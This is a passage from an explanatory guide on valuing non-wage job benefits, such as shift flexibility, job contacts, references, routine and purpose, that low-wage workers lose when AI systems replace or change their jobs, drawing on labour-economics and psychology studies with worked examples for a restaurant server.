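Finally, the assessor should check what else changed when the system arrived. Mas and Pallais found that jobs with attractive features such as flexible schedules often have unattractive ones too, such as stressful responsibilities. A warehouse tool that reduces heavy lifting might come with a faster pace of work. Software that stops a manager from giving friends the best shifts might also stop the manager from making an exception for a worker with a sick child. An assessment that covered only the condition the system was meant to improve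 would be too favorable.

### The server's shift swaps

In version B of the running example, the server can no longer swap shifts. The nearest published value is the 8.9% that Maestas and colleagues found for setting one's own schedule, which is $2,670 a year on the server's $30,000 in wages and tips.

This is an upper estimate for a typical server. Servers who can swap shifts have much less control than workers who set their own schedules, because the manager still writes the rota and each swap requires a willing colleague. Swaps also don't reduce the number of evening and weekend shifts that the staff as a whole must cover. Mas and Pallais found that applicants would pay nothing to choose their own hours instead of working fixed weekday hours, which also suggests a lower value, though few restaurants offer fixed weekday hours.

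A particular server could still lose more than $2,670. Maestas and colleagues found that workers who already have a job feature value it more than those who do not, and a parent with no other childcare might be unable to keep the job without swaps. An assessor who can interview the server can get a better estimate by asking how many shifts the server swapped in the past year and what would have happened without the swaps. If ten swaps each prevented the server from missing a six-hour shift at $20 an hour, they saved $1,200 in pay. The swaps are worth somewhat less than $1,200, because the server would have had more time off without them.

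## How to count contacts, references and first jobs

Insurance and shift swaps benefit a worker while the job lasts, but contacts, references and a work record can help the worker get the next job. A former colleague may tell a restaurant server that a hotel is hiring and recommend the server to its manager. The old manager can give a reference, and a new employer can check that the server turned up on time for two years. None of this has a price, but it can shorten the next job search and sometimes raise the next wage. An assessor can measure both effects.

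Saygin, Weber and Weynandt (2014), in *Coworkers, Networks, and Job Search Outcomes*, cite surveys from several countries in which 30% to 50% of workers found their jobs with help from friends, family or coworkers.

### Why acquaintances hear of more openings

In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances are often more useful to a job seeker than close friends. Close friends tend to know each other and hear the same news, while acquaintances move in other circles and hear of other openings. But close friends also have more reason to help, so he checked which effect was stronger. He asked 54 professional, technical and managerial workers near Boston who had found a job through a contact how often they saw that person at the time. About 17% said at least twice a week, 56% said less often but more than once a year, and 28% said once a year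 or less. Many of the contacts were former workmates or employers.

Granovetter's colleague Donald Light pointed out that most of anyone's ties are weak, so most job news would come through them even if each close friend were more helpful than each acquaintance. Granovetter had no data on how many acquaintances people have, so he could not settle the point. Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job* describes a later experiment that separated the strength of ties from their number. Moderately weak ties, between people with about ten contacts in common, helped most, though the effect varied by industry. An assessor who asks workers only about their friends at work will therefore miss many useful contacts.

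### How former colleagues shorten a job search

People with many employed contacts might find work faster only because capable people tend to have worked together. To separate the effect of contacts from that of ability, economists compare workers who lost their jobs when the same firm closed, tracing everyone each of them had worked with at other firms over the previous five years. If two machinists from that firm had similar pay and experience, but 80% of one's earlier colleagues have jobs and only 60% of the other's do, any difference in how fast they find work is probably due in part to their contacts.

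Cingano and Rosolia (2007), in *People I Know*, measured the contacts of about 9,000 workers from 1,000 closed manufacturing firms in northern Italy by the share of their former colleagues who were in work. When that share was 20 percentage points higher, unemployment was about 7%, or roughly three weeks, shorter. The 2012 version estimates about 8%. If the 20 points came entirely from contacts who had recently changed jobs, the search was about five weeks shorter, compared with two weeks if they came from contacts who had stayed in the same job. The share of contacts in work four years before the closure did not predict the length of the search, which suggests that the effect comes from current information rather than shared ability.

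Glitz (2013), in *Coworker Networks in the Labour Market*, ran a stricter test on 10,916 men who lost their jobs in 1,814 closures in four German metropolitan areas. He used only the differences between networks caused by mass layoffs at former colleagues' later workplaces, which should be unrelated to the job seeker's own ability. A 10 percentage point increase in the share of former colleagues in work raised the chance of having a job the following year by 7.5 points. The estimate is imprecise and far above the half a point he found with a simpler method. The advantage lasted only the first year, and he found no effect on wages.

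Saygin and colleagues found that 21% of 151,432 Austrian workers who lost jobs in closures moved to a firm that already employed a former colleague of someone from the closed workplace. Workers with a former colleague of their own at such a firm were more than twice as likely to get a job there as others from the same closure. In Portugal they were three times as likely, according to Garcia-Louzao and Silva (2024) in *Coworker networks and the labor market outcomes of displaced workers*. This suggests that contacts often recommend the person as well as passing on news of a vacancy.

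### Do contacts help in low-wage work?

None of these studies reports separate results for restaurants or shops, and the evidence on less skilled work is mixed. In Austria, white-collar workers, older workers and Austrian nationals benefited most. In Brazil, *Social Networks and Labor Market Outcomes* (d'Adda, Gagete Miranda and Righetto, 2025) followed almost 14 million workers after mass layoffs. It found that contacts helped manual workers find a new job more than they helped people in cognitive jobs, but raised manual workers' wages less. Contacts often led manual workers into a different occupation, where their skills counted for less. Manual workers are only a rough proxy for low-paid workers here, because they had earned only about 9% less than the others.

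*Coworker Networks and the Role of Occupations in Job Finding* (Gyetvai and Zhu, 2021) found that in Hungary, having a 10-percentage-point higher share of former colleagues in work shortened unemployment by 4%. The most useful contacts for workers in low-skill jobs were people who had done the same job, while workers in high-skill jobs benefited most from people who had done a different one.

Interviews with poor workers show that having a contact may not be enough to get a job. In the 1990s, the anthropologist Katherine Newman studied 200 workers and 100 rejected applicants at Harlem fast-food restaurants. Getting hired there took both well-connected insiders and excellent references, according to *Pennies From Hell*, The Village Voice's review of her book. In Gotham Gazette's *Fast Track From Poverty?* (2006), Newman said that employers took Black workers' recommendations less seriously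 than those of Latino workers. The same number of contacts could therefore help a Black job seeker less than it would help a Latino one.

For *Don't put my name on it* (2005), the sociologist Sandra Smith interviewed 105 low-income Black residents of a midwestern city. Over 80% worried that the job seekers they knew were unmotivated, would take up too much time and energy, or would behave badly at work and damage the reputation of whoever recommended them. People in good standing with their employer would take a chance on someone unreliable, but those in a weaker position were much choosier. In tables from a book by Smith, 78% of job holders who thought job seekers lacked motivation were reluctant to help them, compared with 56% of those who did not think so.

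A count of employed contacts therefore overstates how much help a low-wage worker can expect. Smith's findings also suggest that AI could reduce that help without removing any jobs. If a monitoring system makes workers less sure of their standing with managers, they may recommend fewer people.

### Do low-wage jobs lead to better ones?

The Russell Sage Foundation's *The Long Run Careers of Low-Wage Workers* reports that when Newman went back in 1997 to the low-wage workers she had studied in Harlem, a third had gained more than $5 an hour, a third had stagnated and a third were worse off. After eight years, she told Gotham Gazette, about 25% had worked their way out of poverty and about the same share were roughly where they had started. The rest had found better jobs and kept ahead of inflation, but not by enough to change their lives much. New Hampshire Public Radio (2006) puts the share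 who left poverty at about 20%.

Those who did well had stable childcare, references from earlier jobs, and people who told them about openings. One of them, whom Newman calls Kyesha, worked at a drive-through window, a job that restaurant chains are now trying to automate. After four years she earned 25 cents an hour more than the minimum wage. She moved up through a summer job cleaning the housing project where she lived, where she earned a good reputation and got a permanent post. Eight years after Newman first met her, she was making about $30,000 a year managing the janitors and repair staff at a large project. Her record from the cleaning job seems to have been more valuable than her record from the restaurant.

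These histories can't show how the same people would have done without fast-food work. They also cover the late 1990s, when employers were short of staff. Newman said that experience helps much less when there are few better jobs to move to. An assessor should not credit a first job with all of a later rise in pay.

The loss of contacts, references and experience is hardest to see when a young person never gets a first job, which the fall in hiring in exposed occupations suggests is happening. Research on young people who lose a job gives a rough idea of the size of this loss. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) cite a study in which young men who lost their jobs earned 18.3% less at first and 9.1% less after five years. Someone who would have earned $20,000 a year would lose about $13,700 over five years if the gap narrows evenly.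 That figure includes earnings lost for any reason after losing a job, so it is better treated as an upper limit on the value of the lost references, contacts and experience. It may not apply to people who were never hired.

### When the contacts lose their jobs too

The studies of closures leave out colleagues who lost their jobs at the same time, because those people are looking for work themselves. In Glitz's German data, they made up 30% of the people a worker had worked with in the year of the closure and the five years before it. For a cook who has spent ten years in one kitchen, the share could be close to 100%.

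The remaining contacts also have more people asking them for help. Cingano and Rosolia found that unemployment lasted about 6% longer when a worker's contacts each knew, on average, eight more people who had just lost their jobs. Neumark and his coauthors (2019) report that networks of neighbors worked less well during the Great Recession, which made it even harder for displaced workers to find jobs.

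AI could make this worse than an ordinary closure does, because it can affect one occupation at many employers at once. If one restaurant closes, its order-takers can still call people who take orders elsewhere, but if every chain in the city installs the same system, those contacts are out of work too. The Hungarian results suggest that these are the contacts low-skill workers most need.

Layoffs may weaken a job seeker's network only temporarily. In Glitz's data, when an extra 10% of former colleagues had lost jobs in mass layoffs over the previous five years, the share of former colleagues in work was only 1.3 points lower, presumably because most of those laid off had found other jobs. Multiplying 1.3 by his estimate of 0.75 gives a fall of about one point in the job seeker's own chance of re-employment, compared with 7.5 points if all the laid-off colleagues were still out of work. Those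 who find new jobs may even become better contacts than before, since the Italian study found that recent job changers helped most. The loss is therefore likely to be greatest in the first months after a large wave of layoffs.

### What to record

An assessor can collect four things from workers, preferably starting before the AI system arrives, because people are hard to reach after they leave.

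| What to record | What to ask | What the answer can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How the worker found the current job | Who told you about it, and did anyone recommend you? | A recommendation the worker never heard about |
| Former colleagues in work | Of the people you worked with in the past five years and could still contact, how many have jobs? | Contacts who would not help |
| Time to the next job | When was your last shift, and when was the first one in the new job? | People who have stopped looking |
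| Later earnings | What do you earn now, including tips? (after one year and again after three) | What the worker would have earned without the job loss |

The employer can also report how many of its recent hires came through staff recommendations. Government data are less useful for counting contacts, though the Current Population Survey has a supplement on displaced workers every other January, and state wage records can show workers' later earnings.

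Online job postings are a poor substitute for these records. Beech notes that the National Labor Exchange, a large database of US postings, leaves out jobs that employers fill through referrals or word of mouth. A restaurant that has always found order-takers by asking its staff could stop hiring order-takers without any change in the number of postings. Postings can also overstate the number of available jobs. Beech cites a 2024 analysis in which 18% to 22% of online listings were for jobs that the company never intended to fill.

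### Turning a longer search into money

In version B of the running example, the server is out of work for six months before starting the shop job, which pays about $490 a week. Suppose the server has 40 former colleagues, of whom 28, or 70%, have jobs. Then other restaurants in the city install AI ordering as well, and eight of the 28 lose theirs. The share in work falls by 20 points, to 50%. The cost to the server is

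weeks of search × percentage increase in its length × (weekly pay in the next job − weekly unemployment benefit)

With the Italian estimate of 7%, the search lasts 26 × 0.07 = 1.8 weeks longer. Without unemployment benefit, the server loses about $890. With a benefit of $250 a week, the loss is about $440. The formula uses pay in the shop job because the server would otherwise have earned it in those weeks.

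Under the Hungarian estimate, the loss without benefit would be about $1,020. The Brazilian estimate is 1.4% for a ten percent increase in the share of contacts in work. If that means ten percentage points, the loss is about $360. All these losses are small compared with the $15,000 in wages and tips that the server loses over the six months. They should not be scaled up to value a whole network, because the studies included few workers with almost no former colleagues in work.

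If the six-month search came after the eight colleagues had lost their jobs, the $15,000 already includes the extra weeks, and the assessor should not add them again. The calculation then gives only the part of the loss that came from having fewer employed contacts.

The quality of contacts can matter as much as their number. The Italian workers whose former colleagues were unusually well paid (one standard deviation above average, after adjusting for age and other characteristics) earned about 1.7% more at the start of their next job. For the server, that would be about $430 a year.

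The server's job loss also affects former colleagues. If each of them also has 40 contacts, the server's unemployment lowers the share of those contacts who have jobs by 2.5 percentage points. That makes no difference to colleagues with secure jobs, but one in the middle of a similar six-month search would lose about $110.

### Do measures of adaptive capacity include contacts?

Some researchers now estimate how well workers could cope with losing a job to AI, as well as how exposed their jobs are. Manning and Aguirre built an index of adaptive capacity for 356 occupations that cover about 96% of US workers. It has four parts: workers' typical savings and other liquid wealth, net of unsecured debt; how similar the occupation's skills are to those other jobs need; the density of jobs where its workers live; and the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

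The skills part is an average of the occupation's similarity to every other occupation, with more weight on those that have more jobs or are expected to grow. Suppose there were only two others, neither expected to grow. One has a million jobs and a similarity of 0.9, and the other has three million jobs and a similarity of 0.5. The score would be (0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) / 4, or 0.6. Manning and Aguirre put the four parts on a common scale, average them with equal weights and rank the occupations from 0 to 1.

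Occupations with high AI exposure tend to score well on adaptive capacity. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, have high exposure and a score in the bottom quarter.

The index has no measure of contacts, references or work history. Job density comes closest, since a city with more jobs probably has more people who know of openings, but it doesn't measure whom a worker knows. Every receptionist in the country gets the same score, whether she has worked in five offices or spent 20 years in one that is closing. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that averages by occupation hide such differences, and say that the index isn't meant to capture every factor.

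Contacts would be harder to add to the index than savings or age because, unlike them, the share of a worker's former colleagues who have jobs changes when other people are laid off. An occupation could score well on contacts today and badly after a wave of layoffs, just when its workers needed them. The studies also disagree about whether manual or white-collar workers gain more from contacts, so it is unclear which occupations would rank higher if contacts were included. For a single workplace, an assessor can use the index to compare occupations and then ask the workers about their contacts.

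## How to measure routine, company and purpose

Besides contacts and references that help a worker find the next job, a job provides fixed hours, people to talk to and often a sense of being useful. These daily benefits have no price, so an assessor has to measure them mostly with survey questions, many of which psychologists wrote to study unemployment.

### Marienthal and the latent functions

During the Great Depression, the textile factory that employed most people in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published a study of the villagers in 1933. One woman who had lost her factory job told them that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive". The villagers had far more free time but squandered much of it, and their mood got worse.

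Jahoda later turned these observations into a theory. Earning a living is the manifest, or intended, function of a job. A job also has five latent, or unintended, functions: time structure, social contact, collective purpose, status and activity. Jahoda thought that people need all five to stay mentally healthy, and that hobbies and volunteering rarely provide enough of them. The psychologist David Fryer argued instead that unemployment harms people mainly by making them poor, which leaves them unable to plan or act.

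If Fryer is closer to the truth, replacing a displaced worker's income would make up for most of the harm, but if Jahoda is, the worker would still have lost a great deal. The Marienthal study could not settle the question because the villagers lost their wages and their work at the same time.

### Scales for the latent functions

Researchers usually measure the latent functions with one of two questionnaires. The Access to Categories of Experience scales have three questions for each function. The Latent and Manifest Benefits (LaMB) scale has six for each function and six for financial strain, and it also has shorter versions. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "I often have nothing to do".

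Suppose a restaurant server answers two statements about social contact on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The server gives a 6 to having many opportunities to mix with people and a 2 to seldom meeting new people. To put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, the assessor reverses the negative statement and averages the two:

((6 − 1)/6 + (7 − 2)/6) / 2 = 0.83

If the server loses the job and the answers change to 3 and 5, the score falls to 0.33.

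Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, combined 106 studies that used such measures. Most came from Australia, Europe and North America. The gap in the table is how much higher employed people scored than unemployed people, in standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary between people). The last column shows how many standard deviations better mental health was among people who scored one standard deviation higher on that function but the same on the other five.

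| Function | What it means | Gap between employed and unemployed | Separate link with mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (manifest) | Having enough money | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Collective purpose | Being useful to other people | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | Fixed points in the day, week and year | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Status | Feeling that others value you | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | Regular contact beyond the family | 0.39 | 0.05 |
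| Activity | Having goals that keep you busy | 0.51 | 0.03 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.39 means that about 65% of employed people have more social contact than the average unemployed person. With no gap, the figure would be 50%.

Income has the strongest link with mental health, closely followed by purpose, time structure and status. The six functions together account for 19% of the differences in mental health between people. These are correlations, and poor mental health could be the cause of part of the link, since someone with depression may struggle to keep a job and may also describe their days as empty.

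A more practical flaw is that the scales can count a low-wage worker's lack of free time as a benefit. Agreeing with the LaMB statement "There is usually not enough spare time in my day" raises the activity score. A cleaner with two jobs and a long bus ride between them would therefore score high on activity. An assessor should ask how many hours a person works before treating a high score on that statement as a benefit.

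### Do low-paid jobs provide these benefits?

*The need for work* (Paul and Batinic, 2009) surveyed a representative sample of 998 Germans. Even unskilled manual workers reported more time structure, social contact, purpose and activity than people without jobs. People from higher social classes had the most access to these benefits, known as latent functions of work. *Are workers in high status jobs healthier than others* describes two further surveys, of 565 and 826 people, which largely supported the idea that access to the latent functions helps explain why people in higher-status occupations feel better than others.

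*Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* (Bähr, Batinic and Collischon, 2022) has the most detailed evidence on pay. It uses answers from 9,303 people in Germany, many of whom received welfare benefits. Among people with the same occupation and working hours, purpose and social contact rose with hourly pay up to about €20 and then leveled off, while time structure and activity did not depend on pay. Part-time workers, including those in "mini-jobs", which then paid no more than €450 a month, reported more social contact than full-time workers.

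Among people with jobs, the number of hours made little difference to purpose, contact or status. Activity rose with hours, and financial strain fell. This suggests that when scheduling software cuts a cook's hours, the cook loses money but may keep most of the company and purpose that losing the job would take away. The survey covered each person only once, so it can't show what happens when a person's hours change.

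None of these surveys focused on workers with schedules as unstable as those in Los Angeles fast food. Jahoda assumed that a job organizes people's time. For some of these workers, the job may disrupt it instead, so their time-structure score could rise when the job ends.

### An experiment that separated work from pay

To measure what work is worth apart from the wage, a researcher needs to compare people with and without jobs who receive the same money. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. Bangladesh does not let the refugees take formal jobs, and only 11% of the people in the study had worked in the previous month.

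The researchers recruited 745 men and women aged 18 to 45, five in each of 149 camp blocks, and randomly assigned each block to one of three groups for eight weeks.

| Group | People | What they did | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 165 | A five-minute weekly survey | 50 taka ($0.60) |
| Cash | 165 | The same survey | 450 taka ($5.30) |
| Work | 415 | The same survey, and about three days' work a week | 450 taka on average |

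The researchers estimated that 450 taka was enough to at least double a refugee's normal weekly consumption. The job was to walk around the block four times a day and mark on a picture sheet what 15 neighbors were doing. It took about 2.5 hours a day. The researchers told workers that the information would help aid organizations plan their services. At least 98% of the workers completed their work each week.

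The main outcome was an index of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability. Compared with the control group, work raised the index by 0.21. Cash raised it by 0.06, which was not statistically different from zero, although cash did improve life satisfaction. Work reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for a year-long counseling program for refugee mothers in the same camps. The workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests than either of the other groups.

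When the eight weeks ended, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers one more week. They asked each person for the lowest wage they would accept, then drew a wage at random. Anyone whose minimum was no higher than the draw got the work at the drawn wage, so people had nothing to gain by exaggerating. About 70% were willing to work for nothing, and about 55% would also turn down 200 taka for a short survey to do the unpaid work. The published article's abstract puts the share who would forgo cash to keep working for free at 66%. By any of these counts, most workers got something from the job besides the money. For the 55%, it was worth at least 200 taka a week, or 44% of their usual weekly pay.

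Hussam and colleagues were less able to identify why the job helped. Workers felt worse the longer it had been since their last working day, which suggests that doing the work mattered, not only having a job. The best-supported explanation is self-worth within the family. Men ranked their value to their family higher when they worked and lower when they received only cash, while women ranked theirs higher in both cases.

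The researchers also tested routine by giving some workers a calendar of all their working days, while the rest learned their schedule week by week. The calendar made no difference. The work also didn't seem to help by bringing people together. Workers had about half a conversation more per day than the cash group, a difference too small to be sure of, and the extra conversations took place on their days off. These two results are weak evidence about routine and company elsewhere, because everyone in the calendar test had work to organize their week, and the refugees already spoke to 14 adults and socialized for nearly four hours a day. Someone who lives alone in an American suburb might get most of their conversation at work.

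### From a refugee camp to a restaurant

The experiment shows that work can improve the mental health of very poor people more than the same amount of money does. An assessor can't use it to estimate how large that benefit is in a US or European job, and Hussam and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

In one respect, the camp probably makes work look more valuable than it would elsewhere, because the people in the study had very little to do and 78% of them had symptoms of depression at the start. A server who loses a job in Texas has more ways to fill the day and can usually look for other work. The job in the experiment was also gentler than most service jobs, because workers faced no risk of dismissal, no angry customers and no manager tracking whether they said "thank you".

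In other respects, results from the camp could understate the benefit of work. The work lasted two months, took about 7.5 hours a week, involved few or no coworkers and did not lead to another job. A job that someone has held for ten years may matter much more to how they see themselves.

The willingness to work for free is the finding least likely to apply elsewhere. The participants were choosing between a week of work and a week of idleness, and few had any other offer, so their choice does not show that low-wage workers would accept lower pay for the sake of purpose. Hussam and colleagues suggest that minimum wages may be especially important where the law leaves people with so few options that they will work for nothing.

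### The job guarantee in Marienthal

A more recent trial took place in a rich country, in the same village of Marienthal, which is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From 2020 to 2024, the public employment service offered a job to every resident of the municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. Most participants worked for a social enterprise, in jobs that included carpentry, tailoring and gardening. All the jobs paid at least the collectively agreed minimum wage. Participants first trained for about eight weeks, and nobody who then received an offer turned it down.

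In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the program by sorting the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly choosing which member of each pair would start four months later. Shortly before the second group began work, the first group had more money, time structure, activity, social contact, purpose and recognition. On outcomes scored from 0 to 1, the main effects ranged from about 0.1 to 0.65. Physical health and attitudes to risk changed little if at all. The researchers had not expected attitudes to risk to change, and they take these results as a sign that participants were not simply giving the answers they thought the interviewers wanted.

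Kasy and Lehner also compared participants with unemployed people in similar towns nearby. The gains largely lasted into later years. Some of the improvement in well-being and status came before the jobs started, presumably because people knew work was coming.

This trial is much closer to a European worker's situation than the refugee camp is, but it had no group that received the same money without a job. Participants earned more than they had received in benefits, so some of their gains could have come from the extra income. The program also fitted the jobs to the needs of participants, who had been unemployed for an average of about four and a half years, as Kasy and Lehner report in an appendix. The results are better evidence of what a good job can restore after a long absence than of what a server loses in the first month after a layoff.

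### Life satisfaction after a job loss

Most evidence on ordinary job loss comes from panel surveys, which ask the same people the same questions year after year. Chan, Bales and two colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, reviewed this research in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026). They conclude that unemployment lowers both life satisfaction and mental health, that lost income does not explain all the harm, and that the harm grows as unemployment continues. Studies of factory closures, in which workers lose their jobs regardless of their mood or ability, support a causal link.

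Researchers separate the effect of losing work from the effect of losing income by comparing people whose incomes fell by similar amounts. Suppose a worker's life satisfaction drops from 7 to 6 on a 0-to-10 scale after a layoff that cuts household income by 30%. If people who kept their jobs but lost the same share of income report a drop of 0.2, the remaining 0.8 is the estimated effect of being out of work.

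This method needs accurate income data, which can be hard to get for tipped workers. If a survey misses a server's tips and staff meals, it understates how much income the server loses when the job ends. The calculation would then count some of that missing income as lost purpose or status.

Researchers disagree about how long the harm from job loss lasts. A US study that used newer methods found no lasting effect on people who had returned to work, but a German study using the same methods found that their well-being was still lower at least five years later. Chan and colleagues also cite Danish research on factory closures, which found that workers' risk of death was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher 20 years later, despite Denmark's strong welfare system.

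Money and public support can reduce the harm. One comparison found that closures raised depression almost four times as much in the United States as in Europe. Savings helped American workers cope but made no difference in Europe. These results partly support Fryer's view.

The harm from unemployment also depends on what other people think, and is larger in countries where people feel a stronger obligation to work. In Germany, unemployed people become more satisfied with their lives when they reach retirement age and stop counting as unemployed, although their income and daily routine hardly change. A British study found that unemployment hurts people less when their partner, or many people of the same sex in their region, are also out of work.

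That last result implies that if a restaurant replaces only two of its ten order-takers with AI, each of the two may feel worse than if restaurants across the city had done the same. This does not mean that citywide layoffs do less harm overall. When local unemployment is high, people who keep their jobs can also feel worse, new jobs are harder to find, and losing a job raises mortality more.

### Good days and a worse life

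Chan and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Andreas Knabe and his coauthors, which found that unemployed people rated their lives much lower than workers did but enjoyed their days about as much. People tend not to enjoy working, and the unemployed spend those hours on leisure instead.

A worker can enjoy their free time more than an unemployed person does and still have the same average enjoyment over the day, because they enjoy work less. For example, a worker who is awake for 16 hours might rate their enjoyment 4 out of 10 during eight hours of work and 7 during the other eight, for an average of 5.5. An unemployed person who worries about money and rates the whole day 5.5 would have the same average.

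A survey of mood alone could therefore show no harm from a layoff, while a survey of life satisfaction alone could show a lot. A cook who worked in a hot kitchen with constantly changing shifts could plausibly have better days after losing the job and still be less satisfied with life. Which survey is right depends on whether a good life is one with pleasant days or one the person approves of, and more data won't settle that. An assessor should ask about both and report them separately.

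Unemployment can be harmful even if people with and without jobs enjoy their days equally on average. Unemployed people have more symptoms of depression and anxiety, which a question about yesterday's mood may not detect. Two people who enjoy their days equally on average can also have very different prospects.

### Is company a separate benefit of work?

Chan and colleagues also conclude that social contact does not appear to be an independent benefit of work, contrary to the common belief that a job is valuable for the company it provides. European surveys show that unemployment does not necessarily reduce contact with friends and family, and some find that unemployed people are more likely to be among the most sociable. People who lose their jobs take less part in clubs and outings that cost money, but this seems to be due more to poverty than to losing the workplace. Some also avoid others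 because they are ashamed of being out of work.

If this is right, an assessor who has already counted lost income and lost standing should not count lost company separately. The small separate link in the table above (0.05) and the refugee experiment both support this.

However, the studies that Chan and colleagues cite are about friends, family and clubs, not coworkers, which leaves a gap in the case. Jahoda argued that a job brings people into contact with others beyond their own circle. A laid-off server might see her sister as often as before and still lose touch with the only people she knew from outside her neighborhood. Paul and colleagues also still found a small but statistically significant link between social contact and mental health after adjusting for income and status.

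The German data on mini-jobs don't fit an explanation based on income alone either, because people in some of the lowest-paid jobs reported the most social contact. The Marienthal trial also found gains in social contact, but participants had more money and higher standing too, so its results are consistent with both explanations.

On this evidence, company at work probably adds little to the average worker's mental health once income and status are taken into account. It could still be valuable to particular workers, such as those who live alone or have recently moved to the country. To tell whether lost company is a separate loss, an assessor can ask people who have lost their jobs why they see fewer people. If they can't afford to go out or feel embarrassed, the loss belongs under income or status. If they miss people they saw at work, it is a separate loss.

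The dispute is only about people who lose their jobs, so it does not cover a server who keeps the job but no longer takes orders because customers use a screen. If that server's pay and status stay the same, any effect would have to come from having fewer conversations. Some servers would miss talking to customers, and others would be glad of the quiet.

### Questions to ask workers

As with contacts, the assessor should ask these questions before the AI system is installed and again a few months later. If a chain installs the system in some restaurants first, the assessor can ask the same questions in the others for comparison, much as Kasy and Lehner did with participants who started later.

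Small workplaces limit what such a survey can detect. A common rule of thumb is that each of the two groups needs about 16 / d² people for a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of d standard deviations. That is about 18 people per group for a gap as large as the one in status between employed and unemployed people (0.94), and about 105 for the gap in social contact (0.39). An assessor with 20 workers should therefore rely more on conversations than on average scores.

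The first question below is standard in panel surveys. Questions 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 are adapted from the questionnaire that Kasy and Lehner used. The rest are untested additions for low-wage service work.

1. How satisfied are you with your life as a whole, from 0 (completely dissatisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied)?
2. In the past two weeks, how often were you happy and in a good mood?
3. Are your days usually well organized?
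4. How many people outside your household did you talk to yesterday, and how many of them were coworkers or customers?
5. Does a lack of money stop you from socializing as often as you would like?
6. Do you often feel that you are a valuable part of society?
7. If a ladder showed where people stand in society, with the best-off at the top, where would you place yourself?
8. If you had the same income without this job, how many hours a week, if any, would you still want to do it?
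9. Apart from the pay, what would you miss about this job, and what would you be glad to be rid of?

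## How to choose the comparison: what replaces the lost job

A worker who loses a job loses only the benefits that their next situation does not provide. A restaurant server who gets free staff meals loses that benefit by moving to a shop without them, but not by moving to another restaurant that offers them. The comparison case is the situation against which an assessor measures a loss or gain.

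Some benefits have value only while a person works. For a typical server, being able to swap shifts is worth at most about $2,670 a year, which they would lose by moving to a shop with a fixed rota. A server who retires doesn't lose this value, because they no longer have shifts to swap. The same is true of having a considerate manager. But people need food, health insurance and companionship whether or not they work.

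The table gives hypothetical figures for the server's first year after leaving the restaurant.

| What comes next | Cash in a year | Staff meals | Shift swaps | Late nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original job, for comparison | $30,000 | 250 | possible | yes |
| Similar job at another restaurant | $30,000 | about 250 | up to the new manager | yes |
| Shop job | $25,500 | none | not possible | fewer |
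| Unemployment, with benefits of $250 a week for 26 weeks | $6,500 | none | not needed | none |
| Retirement on a pension | $20,000 | none | not needed | none |
| Guaranteed income equal to the old pay | $30,000 | none | not needed | none |
| Half the old hours, by choice | $15,000 | 125 | possible | half as many |

The assessor also has to judge how long the old job would have lasted without AI. If the server planned to leave after a year, only one year of lost meals counts. If a struggling restaurant would have closed without an AI host, the AI host preserved the cooks' benefits for as long as it kept the restaurant open.

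### Another job

When a worker finds another job, the assessor can compare the two jobs one benefit at a time. The new job may be better in some ways. Suppose the shop pays $456 a month toward a health plan that the server would otherwise have bought alone. That saves the server $5,472 a year, more than three times the retail price of the lost staff meals.

Chan and colleagues point out that people who lose jobs in an ordinary recession can usually expect to return to similar ones, while AI may permanently eliminate some kinds of jobs. If ordering systems spread through a city's restaurants, the server is more likely to end up in a job without tips or meals.

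Governments can also create jobs for people who lose theirs. Chan and colleagues cite research on the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men in environmental work during the Great Depression. Taking part added about a year to their lives and 4.6% to their lifetime earnings, but did not change their wages or employment in the short run. A follow-up survey after a few months could therefore miss much of what a new job is worth.

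### Unemployment

Chan and colleagues suggest that unemployment may be the worst case, because unemployed people want work and cannot find it while many others still have jobs. The harm varies a good deal between people, and many studies find that it is greater for men than for women. In Germany, living with a partner makes the fall in life satisfaction larger for men and smaller for women. The harm also varies with policy, as US states with more generous unemployment benefits saw less damage to health and a smaller rise in suicide risk.

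Unemployment is the right comparison only for the time a worker spends without a job. In version B of the running example, that is the first six months, after which the assessor should compare the restaurant job with the shop job. Treating the server as unemployed for several years would greatly overstate the loss, while comparing only the two jobs would leave out the pay lost during those six months.

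### Retirement

Retirees have no job, but most of them do well. In large US surveys, more than 90% are satisfied with their lives. One study that Chan and colleagues cite followed people through retirement and found that the wellbeing of about 70% hardly changed. About 25% felt worse at first and then recovered, and about 5% improved steadily, often after leaving stressful or unhappy circumstances. No group suffered a permanent decline, though the study included only people who lived for about eight years or more after retiring.

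The 20% to 30% of retirees who feel they were forced out have much lower physical and mental wellbeing than those who chose to retire, and a gap remains after researchers adjust for health and income. Two 62-year-old order-takers with the same pension could therefore fare quite differently if one chose to retire and the other lost her job to an AI system. An assessor should not assume that everyone an employer lists as retired wanted to leave.

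Chan and colleagues attribute the difference between retirees and the unemployed mainly to choice, substitute activities, and social norms and support. Volunteering is one such activity, and its benefits for older adults begin at about one hour a week. Norms probably explain why unemployed people tend to feel better once they reach retirement age. In one European study, their depression fell by 23%. Retirement also speeds up the decline of memory and other mental abilities, which surveys of life satisfaction can miss.

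### Lottery winners

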